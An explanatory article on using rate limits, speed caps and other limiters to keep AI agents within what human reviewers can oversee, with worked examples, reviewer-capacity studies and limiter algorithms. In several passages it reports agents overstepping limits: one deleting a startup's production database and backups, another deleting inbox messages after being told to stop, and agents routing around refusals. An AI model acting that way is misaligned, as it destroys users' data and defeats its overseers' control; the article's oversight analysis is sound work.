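# Rate Limits and Speed Caps on AI Agents as a Means of Human Oversight

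## What rate limits and speed caps on AI agents are

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools over many steps. For example, an online shop's refund agent might read a complaint, look up the order and instruct the payment system to return the money. A *rate limit* sets a maximum number of actions in a given period, such as ten refunds an hour. A *speed cap* sets a minimum delay before or between actions, such as half an hour between the agent's instruction and the payment. Engineers have long used such limits to keep computer systems from overloading. The same limits can support human oversight of agents, because they give people time to see what the software is doing and stop it. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses an agent and is responsible for it, usually chooses the limits, though a bank or other service the agent calls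 can impose its own.

A rate limit governs one product in use and leaves the model as it is, whereas proposals to slow down AI development concern which models should exist, and when. For example, the open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Someone could favour a tight limit on a very capable agent and oppose any pause in research, or the reverse.

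### Why agents outrun the people who watch them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software (the *harness*) carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. The loop can repeat without human input, and a single pass can take seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a median of about 45 seconds for a turn of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop, and it can include many steps.

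A clerk who issues refunds gets tired, goes home, and will probably ask a colleague after the third odd request in a row. An AI agent doing the same job works through the night at the same pace, and the shop can run a hundred copies of it. According to *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a product page from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the company's system can run up to 300 sub-agents at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that a swarm of coding agents at the coding-tool company Cursor peaked at roughly 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour, and that its successor peaks at around 1,000 a second.

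More actions need not mean more work done, though. Lin asked both swarms to rebuild the database engine SQLite from its manual. With one of the models he tried, the older swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours, about seventy times the pace of the newer one. It also produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents editing the same files, and the engineers paused it. The newer swarm passed 80% of the test suite in four hours. A limit may therefore reduce useful work by less than the number of actions suggests, at least where much of the activity consists of agents overwriting one another's edits.

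Both the speed and the volume of AI agents' activity make human oversight difficult. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that agents act too fast for oversight to reliably catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face many intermediate steps, produced faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Reid and colleagues add that the activity compounds with the number of agents.

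### How often and how soon

A rate limit controls how often an agent acts, and a speed cap controls how soon it acts. Imposing one usually does not impose the other.

Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's policy and starts paying $40 refunds on orders that don't qualify. A rate limit of ten refunds a day caps the day's loss at $400, but the agent can send all ten in the first seconds after midnight, before anyone has seen the first.

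Suppose the shop replaces the rate limit with a required one-minute delay between refunds. A single agent can then send at most 60 refunds an hour, so the delay works as a crude rate limit on that agent. But the shop runs 100 copies of the agent, and together they can send 6,000 refunds an hour, worth $240,000, while each copy stays within its cap.

A delay before each action does not limit how many actions an agent can take, but it gives people time to cancel them. If a shop holds every refund for an hour before the money leaves, one agent can still queue 5,000 refunds in a morning, and all of them will go out an hour late unless the shop cancels them first.

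In April 2026, a coding agent working for the start-up PocketOS erased the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to the founder, as reported in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the hosting company Railway let a single call to its API (the interface through which programs use a service) delete everything without asking for confirmation. Any rate limit above zero would have allowed that one call. The website Botcrawl, a weaker source, reports that Railway's chief executive later told the founder the data had been restored, and that such calls now delete data only after a delay. That delay is a speed cap, and it addresses the fault.

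### The other kinds of limit

Deployers can add several more specialised limits to these two.

- A *velocity cap* is a maximum number or total value of payments in a set period. A limit of ten refunds a day would let through ten refunds of $5,000; a velocity cap of $500 a day would stop the first.
- A *concurrency cap* is a maximum number of agents or tasks running at the same time. It closes the gap that the hundred copies exploited: five copies with a minute between refunds can send at most 300 an hour. Reid and colleagues recommend ceilings on concurrent sub-agents, and on the rate of their API calls, partly because sub-agents can keep running after someone has shut down the agent that launched them.
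- A *pacing rule* ties an agent's rate to what its human reviewers can handle. That quantity is *review capacity*, the number of actions people can check properly in a given period. Reid and colleagues would have the deployer set a sustainable load for each reviewer; when the load goes over it, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.
- A *circuit breaker* is an automatic halt or slowdown that starts when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, say when refunds run at three times their usual level. A rate limit applies all the time, whereas a breaker does nothing until something looks wrong. Stock exchanges halt trading on the same principle after a steep fall in prices.

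Stock and derivatives exchanges also cap speed with a *speed bump*, a short delay they add to incoming orders. A speed bump slows everyone who trades on the exchange, whereas a deployer's cap slows only the deployer's own agents.

All of these need a *limiter*, the software component that counts actions and delays or refuses those over the limit. Writing "send no more than ten refunds an hour" into the agent's instructions does not create one, and the model may lose track of that instruction during a long task even if it nearly always follows it. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed system-level rules, such as access controls that block a tool, over instructions telling the agent not to use it.

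### What a limit does for oversight

A limit can give people a chance to review an action before it takes effect. It can also keep losses small until someone notices a fault. Reid and colleagues similarly divide controls in general into prevention controls, which act on the path to a failure, and recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the harm.

The refund agent shows how the two fit together. Let *R* be the most refunds the shop allows per hour across all copies, *V* the largest refund it allows, *T* the hours that pass before someone notices a fault, and *D* the delay, in hours, before each payment leaves. If staff can cancel whatever is still pending, the loss is at most about

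*R* × *V* × (*T* − *D*),

and nothing at all when *D* is longer than *T*. Say the shop allows 20 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, the fault begins at six in the evening, and the first employee looks at nine the next morning. With no delay the shop can lose about $30,000. A six-hour delay brings that down to $18,000, and a 24-hour delay brings it to zero, at the price of making every honest customer wait a day.

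*T* is the weak point here, because a limit does not make anyone look. A tight limit might even lengthen *T*, since wrong refunds attract less attention when they are issued slowly. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests having agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them, which amounts to a rate limit that only a person can reset.

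Keeping losses small is enough when the deployer can absorb or recover them. It works poorly for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of emergency shutdowns and rollbacks. Irreversible actions may be rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share holds elsewhere, a deployer could put a long delay on irreversible actions and leave more than 99% of calls unaffected. It may not hold, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and almost half of them were in software engineering, where people can usually revert a change.

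A delay on one action doesn't have to stop the others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which planned steps depend on the held one and lets the rest proceed. The refund agent could keep answering emails while a $900 refund waits for a person. The paper warns that without something like this, the bottleneck gives organisations a reason to cut back on oversight.

### Reviewing before an action and monitoring during it

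*Review before an action* means that a person must approve the action before the agent takes it. *Monitoring* means that a person watches the agent act and can interrupt it. A deployer can also audit the record afterwards. IMDA describes arrangements ranging from a human approving every action, to approving only critical steps such as large payments, to observing and perhaps checking later.

Having a person approve every action stops working as tasks get longer, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for long and complex chains of action. Anthropic's data show people moving away from it on their own. Newer users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with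 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to active monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment.

A speed cap matters most for review before an action, because it gives the reviewer time to work. Shavit and colleagues raised the idea of slowing the reviewer too, with minimum review times so that people don't approve actions without scrutiny. Monitoring depends more on the rate limit, which keeps actions few enough for a person to follow. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so a person who looks away to read one message may return to find the work finished. With audits after the fact, a rate limit restricts how much damage can build up between them. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people have to assess an agent's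 conduct while it runs.

The deployer chooses how much of this to require. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action. Pace is also a design decision, so a deployer can limit an agent that could send a thousand refunds an hour to twenty.

### From protecting servers to supervising agents

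Rate limits come from web engineering. A server can answer only so many requests a second, and one faulty or hostile program can use up all of that capacity, so servers count each caller's requests and refuse the excess. In 2012 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, gave these refusals their own HTTP status code, 429, "Too Many Requests".

Those limits assumed that callers moved at human speed. tianpan.co's *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans*, an engineer's blog post, describes a service that allowed 100 requests a minute, five times what its busiest customer used, until an agent used up the allowance in three seconds. The post names no company, and 30 milliseconds per request is faster than language models usually plan, so the story works better as an illustration than as a measurement. The post also points out that a per-user count can miss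 twenty agents running in parallel under one user's name.

Protecting servers is still a reason to limit agents, which can swamp other people's systems with requests. A limit meant for supervision also has to count actions by their consequences. A server treats requests more or less alike, but a supervisor cares very little if the refund agent reads a thousand order records and a good deal if it pays out one large sum. When a web server refuses excess requests, the calling program tries again later, which is fine if the only aim is to spread the load. But reviewers gain nothing if the refund agent simply retries until a payment goes through, so the limiter has to hold the refund and send it to a person.

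An engineer can find a server's limit by increasing the load until the server slows down, but the refund agent's limit depends on how many refunds a member of staff can check properly in an hour.

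## How much agent activity people can review

Three quantities determine whether people can check everything an agent does. Let *V* be the number of actions that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time that one proper review takes, and *C* the reviewer time available in that period. (In the earlier loss bound, *V* stood for the largest refund. From here on it means volume.) People can review every action properly only if

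*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) sets out this condition for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets outsiders submit more than the staff can read. Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the values of *L* and *C* are uncertain, and so is how reviewers behave when the load exceeds their capacity. Unlike a patent office, a deployer can set *V* for its own agents.

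Suppose the online shop has one employee who reviews refunds for six hours a day and needs three minutes for each. *C* is 360 minutes, so the employee can check 120 refunds a day. The shop's agents propose 40 refunds an hour around the clock, or 960 a day, which would take 48 hours to review. The employee can check 12.5% of them. If the shop wants a person to check every refund, it must limit its agents to a combined five refunds an hour or hire seven more reviewers.

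Without a cap, the employee can check 120 refunds and let the other 840 through. If 2% of refunds are wrong, that is about 19 a day, and checking a random 120 without mistakes would catch two or three of them. The employee can instead spread the six hours over all 960 refunds, at 22.5 seconds each. Either way, the shop's managers see only the errors the employee catches. Naito points out that institutions respond to the caught errors while the missed ones grow with volume.

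If the volume of agent activity keeps growing, hiring more reviewers delays overload for less time than one might expect. Naito calculates that when the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. With a cap on volume, the load grows only if each review takes longer.

### How long a proper review takes

The three minutes in the example are an assumption, and *L* is hard to estimate because people can always review faster by reviewing worse. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both speed and errors in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on whether to let an agent go ahead, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and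 then asks to send the auditor that file, a request that looks harmless by itself. Each volunteer worked with one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
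| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

At 16 seconds a decision, the shop's employee could review more than 1,300 refunds in six hours, and the shop could truthfully say that a person had approved all 960. But if the employee did no better than the volunteers, they would approve more than half of the bad ones. At 38.6 seconds a decision, the employee could review only about 560. So *L* has to be the time a review of the required depth takes, which may be much longer than the time reviewers spend. Even 38.6 seconds is optimistic for a working day, because the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes and the volunteers found the fuller screens much more demanding.

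Reviewers using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a deployer can satisfy the inequality and still have poor oversight. That screen's advantage over the plain log is also uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated the difference at between 20 points fewer unsafe approvals and 4 points more.

Checking code takes longer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the automatic checks missed. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so 10.8 minutes is probably too high for the review alone. But if a proper check takes about that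 long, a reviewer could check 33 tasks in six hours.

Institutions can't determine *L* just by asking reviewers whether they had enough time, since participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Naito proposes that institutions instead use their records to plot daily workload against missed defects and later reversals, keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise, and occasionally plant known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them.

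### When agents decide faster than people can verify

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares *G*, the rate at which agents generate decisions that need approval, with *H*, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. *H* equals *C* divided by *L*, so *G* ≤ *H* is the same condition in different notation. The paper adds an account of what happens when *G* exceeds *H*.

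As *G* rises above *H*, reviewers have less time for each decision. Once *G* passes some multiple of *H*, which depends on the work, the reviewers and their tools, reviewers can no longer reconstruct what a decision does or how it might fail, and they approve it because the automated tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, because the person with the authority to approve a decision can no longer understand it. After an accident, the reviewer points to the tests, and those trace back to the agent's own report that it had finished.

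Organisations usually respond to failures by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this accelerates the problem, because reading a green tick takes far less effort than reading the code, and reviewers with no spare time will rely on the tick. Their argument is about responsibility, so more checks may well still reduce the number of bad changes, even if nobody understands the changes that get through.

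They see three options. An organisation can limit how much agents produce, make someone answerable for whole batches or systems, or let the agents decide and accept the liability itself. Limiting output preserves individual responsibility, but they concede that it gives up the scale that made automation attractive.

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that review collapses abruptly at the threshold, but they offer no measurements. Hossain and colleagues found something closer to a gradual decline, though their screens differed in information as well as in time. If the decline is gradual, a cap that cuts refunds from 960 a day to 300 improves review even though the employee can properly check only 120. But the same cap achieves little if review collapses at a threshold below 300.

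### Why a cap needs slack

A cap of five refunds an hour fills the employee's day exactly, and that is too tight. Refunds come in bunches and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when the total work fits. For one reviewer, the standard formula is

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time,

where load is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up. Suppose the agents run only during the employee's six hours, when the employee can check 20 refunds an hour. If the agents send 18 an hour, the load is 90% and a refund waits 0.9 ÷ 0.1 × 3 = 27 minutes on average before the employee opens it. At ten an hour the load is 50% and the wait is three minutes. At 20 an hour the queue grows without end.

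The formula assumes that refunds arrive at random moments and that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply as the load approached 100%.

Agents that work through the night make the problem worse. At five an hour, 90 refunds pile up over the 18 hours when nobody is reviewing, and the employee needs four and a half hours to clear them. The 30 that arrive during the day take up the remaining hour and a half. If the employee misses a day, the queue grows by 120 refunds and the employee has no spare time to clear them.

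Slack also has a downside, since at 50% load the reviewer is idle half the time and the agents do half of what they could. A manager will notice the idle hours before noticing any missed errors.

Naito also distinguishes a cap on reviewers' hours from a cap on the work that reaches them. An office that limits its examiners to 100 hours of review a week protects them from overload no matter how much work comes in, but the backlog grows without limit if the average week brings more than 100 hours of work. A rate limit on agents restricts the incoming work, so it can also keep the delay finite.

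### Loss before someone stops the agent

When people monitor an agent instead of approving each action, the deployer needs to know how much can go wrong before someone halts it:

loss before a stop = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to notice and stop.

By the earlier loss bound, a shop that does not delay its payments loses $2,000 if its agent sends two wrong $40 refunds a minute and an employee takes 25 minutes to notice and halt it. With a limit of 12 refunds an hour, the shop loses $200 in the same 25 minutes.

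A deployer can also start from the loss it is willing to bear. Say the shop accepts losing $500 to any one fault, a wrong refund costs $40, and an employee would need 90 minutes to notice and stop it. The agents may then send 500 ÷ (40 × 90) = 0.14 refunds a minute, or about eight an hour. That is more than the five an hour that the shop could allow if a person had to check every refund. (For payments, a velocity cap can bound the total directly.)

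The time it takes to stop an agent can matter as much as the time it takes to notice the fault. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. If the owner needs five minutes to cut off an agent's access, an agent that deletes one message a second will delete 300, while one that deletes a message every 30 seconds will delete ten. A limiter outside the model would hold the agent to the slower rate even if the agent ignored its owner.

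The formula does not help with faults that nobody notices. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study handed over 43 defective pieces of code and were highly confident in most of them.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve every step tend to stop reading the requests, a habit known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under pressure. According to the same study, agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing one request can lead to another.

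Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts a session. Since the paper covers only reports of problems, it can't show how often people use such a mode without harm. Reid and colleagues warn that review can weaken in this way long before a particular failure reveals it.

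The largest body of field data comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews, ordered by how many each person had already done. Between the first and last tenth of these reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, though, and the study didn't measure code quality. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments makes it more likely that reviewers were approving code without careful review, but better code would also need fewer comments.

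People do not necessarily answer prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to decide on every action spent 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action, and approved 40% of the out-of-scope actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for what the agent could do, which reduced the prompts to 11 on average. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The comparison is loose because the two groups didn't see the same prompts. Fatigue can hardly be the whole explanation for such quick decisions, since eight seconds is very quick even for someone on the first few of 18.

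A deployer can also reduce *V* without slowing the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code shows 84% fewer permission prompts when it runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can act without asking. If the shop could cut its 960 reviews by the same 84%, about 154 would remain, which is still too many for one employee to check. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, since nobody reviews what happens inside it. Other products have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step.

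### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request tires the reviewer a little, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines this for a coding agent. Turan assembled 125 actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and deliberately favoured hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them by hand as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions the agent should never take. A *guard*, software that combines fixed rules with a language model, then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard escalates actions above a chosen threshold to a person and lets the others run.

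The labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic, one strict about compliance) and compared their labels. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because a language model played all three reviewers, the kappa is at best a proxy for agreement among human reviewers.

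Turan counted a false alarm as a cost of 1 and letting through an action that the agent should never take as a cost of 50. With a perfect reviewer, those costs favour escalating almost everything, because the guard couldn't separate the dangerous actions from the safe ones well enough. Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action on the *n*th review is

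*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*)),

where *K* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *K* = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too little, it lets some run by itself, and if it escalates too much, the worn-out reviewer waves them through. Safety therefore peaks somewhere below full escalation:

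| Reviews before tiring (*K*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve without measuring fatigue in people, and says that the peak follows from that shape. The reviewer in the model never recovers from fatigue, so the model fits one long session better than a working week. Every figure comes from the same 125 actions, which one person labelled.

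The model does show that the best share to escalate depends on the reviewer's capacity, so a deployer can't choose an escalation threshold by looking at the guard alone. With a rate limit, the shop could instead escalate everything and slow the agents until the reviewer sees no more than *K* requests a day. Turan's 125 actions would then take five days at 25 a day, and if a night's sleep fully restored the reviewer, nothing dangerous would get through. That assumption about sleep is as untested as the fatigue curve.

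### What less time did to patent examiners

Good evidence on review time comes from the US Patent Office, though it doesn't involve AI agents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014; journal version 2017) studied 1.4 million patent applications. The office gives examiners less time per application as they move up the pay scale, and each promotion cuts the hours by about 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't simply get the easier ones.

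Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners through promotions that together cut their time per application by about half. Over those promotions, the share of applications that an examiner granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, against an average grant rate of 68%. The examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, the kind that takes the most work. Patent holders renewed the resulting patents less often and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the additional grants were weaker.

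Promotion can change more than the time examiners get. The highest grades let examiners sign off on their own work, which might also make them more lenient. But grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, where examiners got less time and no new signing powers. Frakes and Wasserman also found no sign that examiners were becoming more lenient regardless of promotion, since the grant rate jumped at promotion and tended to fall afterwards within the top grade.

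These increases came at every promotion, and review never suddenly collapsed. That is closer to a gradual change than to Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold, although an office that still allows ten hours or more per application may be far from any threshold.

More time also seems to help. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman treated a drug patent as more likely to be valid if the European Patent Office, known for strict examination, had allowed the same invention. After the US office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, signs of validity improved for patents on secondary features, such as how a patient takes a drug. For patents on the active ingredient, where the chemical structure makes the search easier, cuts in time had made no difference.

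If the same is true of agents' actions, slowing an agent helps reviewers mainly on hard cases. Three more minutes of review won't improve the check on a $15 refund for a parcel that never arrived, but they might reveal that a customer has claimed the same loss under four names.

Unlike the shop's employee, a patent examiner works under a legal presumption that the application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time without a reason to reject it must grant it. A deployer can instead make unreviewed actions wait or expire. Overload then causes delays rather than bad approvals, at least until the reviewer tries to clear the queue by approving actions without checking them.

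### Whether more time makes a better overseer

All of this assumes that a reviewer with enough time will use it well. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this because, they argue, "oversight degrades the overseer". An employee who approves refunds all day, for example, no longer gets the practice in handling them that makes an odd one easy to spot. They trace the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case when it fails. A person who seldom has to intervene also loses track of what the system is doing.

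Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk of a feedback loop in training, though they have not observed it. Developers often use people's approvals as a signal of success. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful.

Skill in the underlying work clearly seems to help reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners caught 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The claim that supervising agents wears the skill away is more of an extrapolation, based on older research into automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and early findings such as weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people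 who often used agentic tools caught about as many defects as people who didn't, but a single session with 36 people would probably miss a slow decline. The patent examiners did not grow steadily more lenient with years in the job, but they did the searching and comparing themselves, so they kept practising the skill that Mitchell and colleagues expect an agent's overseer to lose.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They also expect agents to change faster than users can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but argue that a person worn down by long sessions won't read them closely.

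If they are right, a rate limit solves only part of the problem. Having three minutes to review each refund is of little use to an employee who has forgotten what a fraudulent claim looks like, and a slower agent might make the job duller. Mitchell and colleagues instead propose that deployers combine several changes to the reviewer's work.

Some measures make the reviewer think before approving. The shop could have the employee decide on a refund before seeing the agent's recommendation or, when a large payment comes up, ask what evidence would change the employee's mind. Others save attention for the decisions that need it by setting clear limits on what the agent may do alone, checking simple facts automatically, and grouping related actions for review.

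The shop could also test whether review still works. It is a warning sign if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if the employee approves a wrong refund planted as a test, which Mitchell and colleagues call a canary. Such a test can make a reviewer more alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

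The remaining proposals concern training and how the work is organised. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn what kinds of errors to expect. They would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts. Nobody who gains from an approval would be allowed to give it, and reviewers would not be judged by how many requests they clear.

Most of these measures take time out of *C*. Suppose the shop's employee spends one of the six hours handling refunds without the agent, and the shop plants ten canaries a day that take three minutes each to review. That leaves 270 minutes for real requests, enough for 90 refunds instead of 120. The most the agents can send then falls from five an hour to 3.75.

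## How a rate limiter works

Once the shop has set a limit, say 20 refunds an hour, software has to enforce it on the agents. The rate limiter sits between the model, which writes refund requests, and the software that carries them out. It handles each request in four steps.

1. It identifies the caller, which tells it which counter to use.
2. It works out how much that caller has done recently, including the new request.
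3. It compares the total with the limit.
4. It lets the request through, holds it until there is room or a person approves it, or refuses it.

### Who is calling, and what counts

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that defines the web's "429 Too Many Requests" reply, lets each server decide how to identify callers and count their requests. This choice is awkward for agents, which can act under their own name or a person's. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a *gateway*, a single entry point for an agent's calls to tools and models, as part of its AgentCore product. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* covers both cases. If the agent passes on the identity of the employee who started it, its calls count against that employee's limit. If it logs in as itself, limits on individual employees don't apply, and the deployer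 has to add a limit for the agent.

The shop's limiter should also count refunds when the agent requests them, because agents often make calls in parallel. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time, under a cap of $5,000. A limiter that adds up completed transfers lets all three through because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. Counting requests does mean that a payment that later fails still uses up part of the cap.

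### What the agent receives when the limiter refuses

A 429 reply can include a waiting time, which is 3,600 seconds in the standard's example. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes a reply that also names the limit the caller exceeded.

*RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard, proposes that servers report how much of a caller's allowance remains, for example 50 requests for the next 30 seconds, so that the caller can slow down before the server refuses its requests. It also defines a separate reply for request patterns that suggest a mistake or an attack. The reported allowances are only hints, and a server may still refuse a caller that has allowance left.

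When the limiter refuses a request, the model may wait, try again at once or look for another way to do the task. Having the harness wait is safer, because then the model has no refusal to work around. Polli and colleagues also warn that callers who receive the same reset time tend to return together. A limiter that makes a hundred refund agents wait until three o'clock should therefore add a random extra delay for each.

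Besides refusing a request over the limit, a limiter can delay it or send it on with a mark, according to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook. Delaying takes more work to build, since the limiter must store the requests and release them at the right time. But it suits agents better, and *Rate Limiting and Throttle*, a design guide for people who build agents, recommends it, with a timeout after which the agent hands the task to a person or gives up. A marked refund would go out immediately and move to the top of the list for the next audit, so marking helps only if the shop can get the money back.

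### Token buckets

Most limiters use one of a few counting methods, and the *token bucket* is among the most common. The limiter keeps a notional bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and adds new ones at a rate *r*. Each action costs one token, and an agent that finds the bucket empty has to wait. (These tokens have nothing to do with the word fragments, also called tokens, that language models read and write.)

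In a time *t*, an agent can spend the tokens that were in the bucket at the start plus those added since, so it can take at most

*b* + *r* × *t*

actions. With a bucket of 10 and one new token a minute, that is 10 + 60 = 70 in the first hour. If the agent keeps going at full speed, it gets 60 in each later hour, or 1,450 in the first day. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost, so an agent that has been idle for a week can still send only 10 actions at once.

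This example is adapted from the textbook, with milliseconds changed to minutes. The bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three minutes, and the agent asks for one refund a minute. The first five requests go through. At the sixth, the bucket holds only two-thirds of a token, so the limiter blocks the request.

The refill rate limits the reviewers' average load, while the bucket size limits how many requests can reach them at once. A deployer can also make every request pass through two buckets, a small one that keeps bursts short and a larger one that refills more slowly and limits the daily total.

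### Fixed and sliding windows

A *fixed window* is simpler. The limiter counts refunds from the start of each hour, stops at 20, and resets to zero when the next hour begins. Twenty refunds at 13:59 and another twenty at 14:00 count toward different hours, so 40 can go out within two minutes. Scrimba, a site that teaches programming, tested this with a limit of 100 requests and got 200 through. Even a non-malicious agent will do this if its job runs out of allowance and resumes on the hour.

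A *sliding window* always covers the last 60 minutes. The exact version, a *sliding log*, stores the time of every action and counts those less than an hour old. In Scrimba's test, it let through 100 actions.

Large web services find the log expensive, so some estimate instead. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, explains the method used at the internet company Cloudflare, which keeps only two counts, one for the current window and one for the window before. Say the limit is 50 requests a minute. A caller made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is

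42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5,

and the caller has almost reached the limit. On 400 million requests, this *sliding counter* wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003%.

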